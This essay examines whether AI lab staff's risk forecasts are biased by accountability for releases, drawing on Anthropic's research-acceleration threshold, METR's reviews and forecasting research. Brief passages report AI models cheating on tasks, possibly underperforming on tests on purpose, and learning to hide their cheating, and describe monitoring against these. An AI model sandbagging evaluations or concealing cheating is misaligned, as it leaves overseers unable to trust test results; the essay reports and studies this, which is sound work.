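"Twice as fast" means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. The policy's February 2026 wording could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

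Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay a release. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. All this costs money and attracts scrutiny, but it is much less of a burden than a postponed launch would be for the invented researcher's team. Staff therefore had less reason to deny that the threshold had been crossed than they might have had under a stricter policy.

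### Asking the people who use it most

When Anthropic assessed the risks of automated research in February 2026, it relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models. Most of this evidence wasn't public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

The company's system cards in 2025 and 2026 also reported surveys that asked staff whether a new model could replace a junior researcher and how much faster it made their own work. In one card, heavy users gave a median answer of twice as fast and an average of over three times, according to *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The model also scored close to the maximum on all of the company's tests of AI research, so the tests couldn't show how much further its abilities went, and the opinions of staff mattered more.

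Heavy users were well placed to answer because they use the model for real research every day and know what a junior colleague does. But they also work for the company releasing it, and some had probably helped to build it, which could make them reluctant to say that it can replace a researcher. Enthusiasm could instead lead them to overstate how much it speeds up their work, since the people who use a tool most tend to be those who find it most helpful. It is hard to tell from the choice of respondents alone which way such a survey is biased.

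In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

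People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but took 19% longer. The trial used early-2025 tools, so staff using later models probably did get faster, but they could still misjudge by how much. When Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain with its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for not disclosing the question it had asked or how long people spent answering it.

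By October 2026, staff were saying in informal polls on the messaging service Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. It may still be less inflated than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments in equal measure:

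pace of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

This model shows why a doubling is so demanding in the policy's example. If computing power still grows 3-fold in a year, reaching the 81-fold total requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. With the same computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra's range is about 4 to 9 times, which she raises to around 10 because good ideas get harder to find. A 12-fold gain for each researcher could therefore mean only a doubling for the company. If researchers worked twice as fast, the median answer in the earlier survey, algorithmic progress would speed up by only about 1.4 times (√2).

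### Just under two

Anthropic published its next full risk report in August 2026. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

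METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year brings 1.97 years of normal progress, about 11 days short of the two years that would meet the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR got 1.97 from the company's own figures, and nothing suggests that anyone had adjusted them to stay under the threshold, although an estimate so close to a limit invites suspicion, as the deficit forecasts of euro countries did. The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and that the threshold might already have been crossed. This looks more like underreporting than motivated reasoning, because whoever wrote the private version clearly knew about the uncertainty. Anthropic may have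 had commercial reasons for saying less in public, besides any wish to seem safe.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. However, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The insiders and the reviewers therefore mostly agreed on the answer but disagreed about how much doubt to convey to the public.

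METR also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Reviewers objected mainly to the company's account of the speed, whereas one would expect them to object mainly to its view of the harm if a stake in the release distorts forecasts of harm more than forecasts of capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents.

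### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Alongside that review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training details such as the computing power used, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

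Most of the METR team concluded that, on tasks with clear criteria for success, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty, since other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

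Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump in capability and no lasting change in the rate of progress. That reading is hard to defend once the labs' unreleased models are included, but even a careful outsider who couldn't see those models could easily have reached it.

It is less certain how much of this was due to AI. METR guessed about 80%, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Anthropic staff had no consensus. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more.

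The 80% matters because the policy compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Suppose the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the rate would have been 1.2, so the current rate is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times as high. Someone who emphasised this comparison could argue that the threshold hadn't been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the same report and concluded that it had. People with no stake in the answer could disagree about this.

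Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

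### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic's position changed across the three versions of its IPO prospectus that Zinner compares. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

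The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the prospectus covers the company's whole research effort. It makes sense for the policy to count expected acceleration, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished.

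Accountability for delivery should discourage a lab from volunteering this answer, but Anthropic gave it in a prospectus, and investors can sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. Some investors may also find rapid progress attractive. Meeting the threshold doesn't stop a release, so Anthropic had fairly little to lose by saying so. It is hard to know whether it would have said the same thing in a safety report if a launch had depended on it. METR's work may have influenced the timing, although Anthropic had said it was close to the threshold before METR published anything.

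The new determination is also harder to check than the old one. METR could examine the acceleration in Anthropic's existing data, but a claim about future models depends on the company's forecasts, which Anthropic had redacted from METR's report. The prospectus doesn't specify which models the claim covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

### What outsiders had expected

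In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot on the same subject. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, estimated the chance that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029. This meant that AI would progress as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which is how much more computing power the older algorithms would need to match the newer model. For example, training a model with twice the computing power and algorithms that need half as much for the same performance is a fourfold increase.

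| Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outdoes human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The question is still open, and METR's November finding doesn't answer it, because at double speed six years of progress takes three years, not the two the question requires. But METR's baseline is more recent, and AI progress had already sped up in 2024, so a doubling since then might be closer to a tripling of the 2018–2024 rate. The finding covers only one company, Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled more than two years before the deadline, which makes the superforecasters' 8% look rather low.

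Well-informed outsiders were still underestimating the acceleration in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

| Who | Estimated speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Greenblatt, forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
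| Anthropic's August risk report, private version | Just below 2 times, possibly more |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's findings | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, November | About 2 times |

These estimates aren't fully comparable, because some measure AI's contribution and others measure the total pace. Even so, Anthropic's public figure, though understated, was closer to METR's conclusion than Greenblatt's forecast was. The lab's researchers had better information, and any effect their stake had on their published judgement didn't outweigh that advantage.

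The pilot's participants disagreed far more about harm than about speed. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a chance below 0.5% and the median expert one above 18%. Asking them to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. None of them was answering as part of a team with a model to release, so people can reach very different estimates of AI risk without that pressure. With only 18 participants, though, the medians could easily have been different.

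### Reviewers who need the lab's permission

Outside reviews don't always find fault. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed whether it or similar models could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. One worry was that the model might deliberately underperform on tests, which would make it look safer than it was. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and judged this unlikely, though it caught the model cheating many times. OpenAI also filled in a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

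That is mild evidence that labs don't routinely hide danger from their reviewers. But METR's confidence came partly from OpenAI's own answers, so the review was only partly independent. If a lab's staff had sincerely talked themselves into believing a model was safe, their checklist answers would probably reflect that belief.

A handful of reviews can't show that having a stake biases a lab. Anthropic's public figure erred on the reassuring side, but a careful team with no stake might also have written "less than 2" when its best estimate was 1.97. Bias would appear as a pattern of errors in the same direction. If a lab's errors were equally likely to go either way, a reviewer who disagreed with it should find it too reassuring about half the time, and five such findings in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). This calculation assumes that the reviews are independent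 and that the reviewers don't lean towards worry themselves. METR wrote all the reviews discussed here, and several of them concern the same company.

METR says it takes no payment from Anthropic, but several of the labs it evaluates give it access to models and free tokens (the units companies use to bill for model use). It can do work like the November study only if a lab agrees. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be gentle, though METR's verdict on the February report suggests that it can resist this pressure. Labs that expect an embarrassing result can also decline to take part, unless a law requires an audit, so the published reviews may make labs look better than they are.

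The terms of access also vary. For the November reports, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on that information. The terms were stricter for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, because Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions, but if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known about the review.

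## Could inside information or selection explain the differences?

Insiders and outsiders would probably give different estimates of AI risk even if nobody at a lab had to ship anything. Insiders have information that outsiders lack, and people who take jobs at labs tend to hold different views from people who turn them down. Both groups also have reasons to sound calm or alarmed that are unrelated to product releases. A gap between their forecasts therefore wouldn't show that accountability for shipping caused it. Similar forecasts wouldn't show that accountability has no effect either, because other causes could offset it.

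### Two and a half months ahead

In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses that the inside information from a job at a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as knowing today everything he will know in about two and a half months. The lab staff he asked gave a similar answer on average, though he didn't run a proper survey. He already talks to lab researchers all the time and hears a lot of rumours, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from the job.

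The figure is low partly because employees mostly learn their own company's secrets and have to wait for everyone else's. Companies also now release models sooner after finishing them. OpenAI completed the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to balance a model's size against its training data, before DeepMind published them. But the success of ChatGPT seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

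Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety: how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong, and how colleagues react to bad news. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views on the risk from misaligned AI because of what they learned at work, while others say it made little difference.

A head start of two and a half months helps very little with a forecast about 2036. Knowing how a lab handles safety problems should stay useful for longer than early news of a model. Commenters on *How useful is the information you get* added that insiders learn from running their own experiments, which a crystal ball wouldn't let them do. One also suggested that employees who are sure their company has the secret to something may ignore outside research on it.

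Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink at first, as competition pushes companies to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow a lot. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research might pull so far ahead that it could keep its best models to itself. Each month would also bring more progress. If progress doubles in speed, two and a half months bring what used to take five. This may already have started. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled surprised outsiders, including Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

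### How much bias can knowledge make up for?

A forecaster who knows more can afford some bias and still be more accurate. For any set of estimates,

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth. Variance is the standard deviation squared, and it measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. The formula works because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. The deviations average to zero, so squaring and averaging the errors leaves only the squared bias and the variance.

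All the figures in this table are invented. They are in percentage points, and the insider's estimates scatter less because she knows more.

| Forecaster | Standard deviation | Bias | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Insider, unbiased | 15 | 0 | 225 |
| Insider, somewhat biased | 15 | 10 | 325 |
| Insider, very biased | 15 | 16 | 481 |

The insider forecasts more accurately than the outsider as long as her bias is below √(400 − 225), or about 13 points. If the true risk is 20% and the researcher, three weeks from a release, has convinced herself that it is 4%, her bias is 16 points, and a lab would get a better forecast from the outsider.

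The result depends heavily on how much inside knowledge helps. If it reduces the standard deviation only from 20 to 19, a bias of just over 6 points cancels the advantage. Shlegeris's estimate suggests the advantage may be about this small for distant risks, but the Federal Reserve staff's lead over private forecasters shows it can be large for nearer events.

The number of forecasters also matters. If ten unbiased outsiders make independent errors, averaging their estimates cuts the expected squared error from 400 to 40. Averaging ten insiders cuts their variance from 225 to 22.5, but a shared bias of 10 points would still add 100, for a total of 122.5. So one insider with this bias is more accurate on average than one outsider, but the average of ten such insiders is much less accurate than the average of ten outsiders. Real outsiders read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes,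 so averaging would reduce their error by less. Still, several people contribute to a lab's risk assessment, and adding more colleagues who share a bias won't remove it.

### Who joins and who leaves

People who expect slow AI progress have less reason to join a company that is betting on fast progress. Among those who expect fast progress and worry about it, the decision often depends on whether they think they can help. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a piece of career advice, argues that some jobs there reduce risk even if the company increases it overall. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues the opposite, partly because safety techniques can also help companies turn models into products. After reading these, two people with the same estimate of the danger could make different choices, with one joining a lab and the other staying outside.

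Joe Carlsmith was worried about AI risk before he joined a lab. In November 2025 he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He believed he was a good deal more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, but he also thought the company did more good than harm. A survey that found him worried a month later would be measuring what he already believed when he arrived.

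Selection also happens when people leave. Take an imaginary lab with 100 staff, half of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and half at 5%. The average is 17.5%. If 20 of the worried staff resign, the average among those who remain is

(30 × 30% + 50 × 5%) ÷ 80 = about 14.4%.

The lab now looks more optimistic, and its former staff look twice as worried as its current staff, though nobody has changed their mind.

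OpenAI and Anthropic have both had prominent resignations over safety in recent years, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). The researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*), but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later.

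Many researchers leave AI labs for reasons other than to speak freely, so it would be a mistake to treat people like Coxon as insiders who are finally free to tell the truth. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of June 2026, which makes them both former and current lab staff.

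Among people who leave labs, the most alarmed also get the most attention. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views for Coxon's posts. Few people announce that they left a lab because the risks seemed manageable. Resigning in public also means taking a position, and in Tetlock's experiments, taking a position made people defend their views less thoughtfully.

Many people who worry about AI risk stay at the labs. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow AI down if necessary. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,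 said he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior people at AI developers are more concerned, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

If Marks is right, his remark counts against the claim, because senior staff usually own more shares and answer for more of what the company ships. But senior staff also know more, and a company whose founders set it up partly to avoid AI's dangers will naturally have worried people at the top. The remark is also one person's impression, and it is about AI in general rather than any model about to go on sale.

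### Reasons to sound calm, and reasons to sound alarmed

Staff with shares in a lab lose money if a warning holds back its products. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee wrote that this had only a tiny effect on their thinking. They were more concerned about the influence of friends and colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader replied that people can't observe everything that affects their decisions. Moore and colleagues' experiment with advisers supports both points, since pay seemed to bias judgement less than working for one side did, and people underestimated their own bias. Carlsmith accepted that shares could bias his judgement but decided to keep them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security.

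Other pressures affect what people say more than what they believe. Anthropic used to have non-disparagement agreements that barred people from criticising the company or revealing the restriction. It has since stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated the right to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his own work there. He still expected informal social pressure and knew that readers would treat his writing differently.

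AI companies also have reasons to exaggerate the risks. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". A company that warns of extinction is also telling investors that it may be building the most powerful product in history. The warning could also attract recruits who want to work on the world's most important problem, and encourage governments to regulate hypothetical catastrophes instead of the harm products do today, with rules only the richest companies can afford to follow.

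The timing makes this more plausible. Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slowing AI development only days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Its prospectus devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the critics are right, we would expect labs to exaggerate distant danger, which doesn't threaten sales, and play down the danger of their current models. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). His statement fits this pattern, but he could also be right about both.

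But people with nothing to sell give similar warnings, and some of the highest estimates come from MIRI, which has no product. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer gained from raising the company's value (though he still owned shares in OpenAI). The threat of lawsuits could explain the long list of risks in the prospectus. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated pause, the first such proposal from a frontier lab according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause would have restricted Anthropic's own business, but it depended on competitors agreeing too, so Anthropic gave up little by proposing it.

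Marketing probably can't explain why so many researchers are worried, but exaggeration could hide the effect of accountability. If wanting to sound important adds 10 points to an insider's risk estimate and wanting to ship a product subtracts 10, the two biases will cancel out in a survey. A researcher three weeks from a launch has only the second motive, so their estimate would be too low.

Independent researchers have interests of their own. They need funding, and many funders give money because they think AI is dangerous. Researchers known for a high or low estimate may also be embarrassed to change it. Some have a financial stake. Carlsmith owned shares that rise and fall with the AI industry before he joined Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. When he joined a think tank to work on AI risk, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*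 that he had a significant conflict of interest "that isn't going away".

### Following people as their jobs change

The most informative study would collect forecasts from the same people before and after they became responsible for a release. Comparing each person with her earlier self would remove most of the selection problem. It would also need fewer people. Detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations between insiders and outsiders takes about 350 people in each group. If two forecasts by the same person have a correlation of 0.8, comparing changes in forecasts would take about 140 people who moved into the role and 140 who didn't.

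Some of the baseline already exists, because Carlsmith published many of his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic. He said he was glad to have done so, in case the company turned out to be an echo chamber. But he declined to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. If his risk estimate fell, it would be hard to know whether he had learned something new or had just picked up the views of those around him.

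Tracking risk estimates from people who move off a release team could help separate the effect of inside information from that of accountability, because these people keep what they learned but no longer answer for the launch. If their estimates fell when they joined and stayed low after they left, inside information would be a good explanation. If the estimates rose again soon after they left, accountability would be a better one. This works only if people move for reasons unrelated to how worried they are, so a lab should use scheduled rotations or, ideally, choose at random who moves first.

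A lab could get a quicker answer by comparing its safety staff with its product staff. The two groups have access to much of the same information, but they chose different careers, and the safety staff were probably more worried to begin with. Asking both groups about a rival's model as well would help. For example, product staff might put the risk from their own model at 4% and from a similar rival model at 10%, while safety staff say 9% and 12%. Product staff are more optimistic about both models, which could be a matter of temperament. But temperament doesn't easily explain why they favour their own model by 6 points when safety staff favour it by only 3.

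Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 offers another opportunity, because it gave employees' shares a daily market price. If the whole stock market rises because of an interest rate cut, an employee with a lot of shares has more to lose from a delayed release, though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Researchers could check whether her risk estimates then fall compared with those of a colleague who has few shares. They would need anonymous forecasts from before and after the listing, and would have to exclude price changes caused by news about AI.

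Differences in employees' plans for their shares are of limited use for judging how much they care about the share price. Anthropic has matched some early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. An employee who has pledged half has less personal wealth at stake, but charity receives four dollars for every dollar of shares she pledged, so she may care even more about the price.

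A study of shares would also test only part of the claim. Even if the share price did not affect forecasts, answering to a manager who has promised customers a date could still affect employees' judgement.

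## Which arrangements would make insiders' forecasts better?

A lab would probably get more honest forecasts from its staff if it hid their individual answers from managers, and a better list of dangers if outsiders wrote their own before seeing the lab's. Both ideas rest on evidence from other fields, because no frontier lab seems to have published a test of either. American states have begun to regulate how labs handle risk, but their laws don't hold anyone accountable for the accuracy of a risk forecast.

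### From missed threats to false alarms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the clues they had. The agencies then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and critics blamed them for drawing too many connections. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this cycle "accountability ping-pong".

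An agency can miss fewer threats by warning on weaker evidence, even if it gets no better at telling dangerous countries from harmless ones. Suppose analysts score how threatening the evidence about each country looks. In this invented example, harmless countries average 0 and dangerous ones average 1.5, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| When analysts issue a warning | Dangerous countries they miss | Harmless countries they wrongly accuse |
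| --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| Score above 0 | 7% | 50% |
| Score above 0.75 | 23% | 23% |
| Score above 1.25, once better analysis has raised the dangerous countries' average to 2.5 | 11% | 11% |

After a bad miss, the agency lowers its threshold from 1.5 to 0. It then accuses half of the harmless countries, critics complain, and it raises the threshold again. Only better analysis reduces both misses and false alarms. A lab would go through the same cycle if it punished safety staff for delaying a harmless model and later for passing a harmful one.

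Fear of blame also makes people word forecasts vaguely. Readers can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten, so nobody can show that the forecaster was wrong. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk is similarly open to interpretation.

Tetlock and Mellers want analysts to give numerical probabilities, and agencies to penalize them equally for guessing too high and too low. Politicians would decide separately how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In a lab, the invented researcher can now decide for herself whether the risk is too high for a release, by writing 4% when her probability is 20%. Under the proposed arrangement she would give only her probability, and executives would have to make that decision.

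They also want opposing camps to agree in advance on what would change their minds. In their example, people who see China's intentions as defensive might agree to cut their confidence from 90% to 75% if its navy became more aggressive than they had expected. A lab and its critics could do the same before a safety test.

Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how much more accurate intelligence agencies could become, and they see why no agency would want to be the first to try. That agency would reveal its mistakes, its scores might look poor beside those of prediction markets, and the critics it invited in might often win. A lab about to sell a product has the same reasons to wait for its competitors to try first.

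### Scored forecasts that managers can't see

Probability scoring has worked well outside the agencies. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe a contest with more than 200 questions on world events, which the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Training people to avoid common biases improved the winning team's forecasts by about 10%, and having them work in teams or trade in prediction markets improved them by about another 10%. The team's forecasters were hardly overconfident. But unlike AI lab researchers forecasting long-range risks, they had no product to ship and soon learned whether they had been right.

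For a lab, hiding the forecasts may matter more than scoring them. Suppose that writing 20% would cost the researcher $5,000 of her bonus. Writing 4% instead worsens her expected Brier score by about 0.05, so to make honesty pay, an accuracy prize would have to be worth

$5,000 ÷ 0.0512 = about $98,000 per Brier point.

If her manager never sees her answer, she no longer risks the $5,000, so even a tiny prize is enough reason to answer honestly. Anonymity also helps with recruitment. Tetlock had to promise it before wary professionals would take part in an earlier study of 284 experts.

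Secrecy therefore reduces underreporting but doesn't correct biased beliefs. Scores on shorter-range questions, such as how many security incidents the lab will have this year, might show a sincere forecaster that she tends to be too optimistic. Neither secrecy nor scoring will reveal a failure mode that isn't on the form, unless the lab also rewards people for proposing new questions.

People can also game scores. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could raise their unit's accuracy by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right", and that analysts competing on accuracy might withhold information from each other. Scoring whole teams reduces this withholding. Having someone outside the lab write the questions and judge the outcomes would make it harder to add easy questions.

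No frontier lab seems to publish scored forecasts of harm from its staff. Anthropic surveys its staff, but its informal Slack polls normally show colleagues who chose what. Forecasting anonymously would take each person perhaps an hour or two a month. The bigger drawback is that nobody could ask a forecaster what she has seen. Staff could attach unsigned reasons to their forecasts, and the lab could reward both good reasons and accuracy, because the hybrid group in Chang and colleagues' tournament, which was judged on both, was nearly as accurate as the group judged only on accuracy. But in a team of five, a manager might recognise whose reasons they were.

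### Taking the assessment away from the team that ships

A lab could instead have people with no part in the release estimate its risks, mainly to reduce biased belief. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, even advisers on a flat fee favoured the side they worked for, so taking away a safety researcher's shares probably isn't enough if she still reports to the head of the product. The record of governments that moved budget forecasts out of the finance ministry is mixed, but offers some support for this separation.

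Labs have partly separated assessing risk from making decisions. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report, but the chief executive helps decide whether it is adequate and also answers for the company's success. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety staff advises and company leaders decide. In both companies, the assessors and the product team have the same employer, so a delay that threatens the company also threatens the assessors.

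A good argument against going much further is that people who don't build a system may not know how it fails. At NASA, the engineers who worked on the shuttle estimated its risk far better than managers who were further from the hardware. Because OpenAI's researchers were training a model and reading its reasoning, they discovered that it could learn to hide its cheating. A separate team would have to learn such things from the builders, who may share less with people who can stop their launch.

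Separation can also make assessors less useful. Tetlock and Mellers worry that fully insulated intelligence analysts would start writing only for each other, like academics, and neglect what decision makers urgently need to know. But they also cite evidence that independent central banks manage the trade-off between unemployment and inflation better than dependent ones. Central banks set interest rates as well as make forecasts, though, whereas a safety team that only advises may be independent but easy to ignore.

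Responsibility for harm can also sharpen attention. Tetlock and Mellers cite a 1983 experiment by Kruglanski and Freund in which accountability made people take evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously. If a lab tells its builders that safety is now another team's job, they may stop looking for trouble. And if the new team is held responsible for every accident but not for any delay, it gains by warning about everything, and executives will learn to discount its warnings.

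Forecasts might keep most of the builders' knowledge if the builders listed the ways the model could fail and handed over their evidence, and people outside the release team estimated the probabilities. The builders could still leave out an awkward failure, so this works best if they are also accountable for what they omit. The assessors would need time to get to know the model, so starting during training would cause less delay than starting three weeks before a release. The builders would also have less finished work to defend at that stage.

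### A second opinion, given first

Outside reviewers usually begin with the lab's own assessment. The fault-tree experiments suggest this is a mistake, because people who see an incomplete list have trouble noticing what is missing. If reviewers first wrote down their own list of risks, with probabilities, the lab's assessment couldn't influence their initial estimates.

Two independent lists also make it possible to estimate how many dangers both sides missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose the lab lists 12 failure modes, the reviewers list 10, and 6 are on both lists. The reviewers have found half of the lab's 12, so perhaps they have found half of all there are. The estimated total is

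12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the two lists contain 16 different failure modes, so about four are missing from both. The number missing is probably higher, because both sides will think of the obvious dangers, which makes the overlap too large. Even so, a lab would learn that its list of 12 was far from complete.

Only this arrangement, of the four, directly targets missed failure modes. It could also expose biased belief, though a gap between the two sets of probabilities wouldn't show which side was wrong. Reciprocal scoring wouldn't show that either, because the lab has evidence that the reviewers lack.

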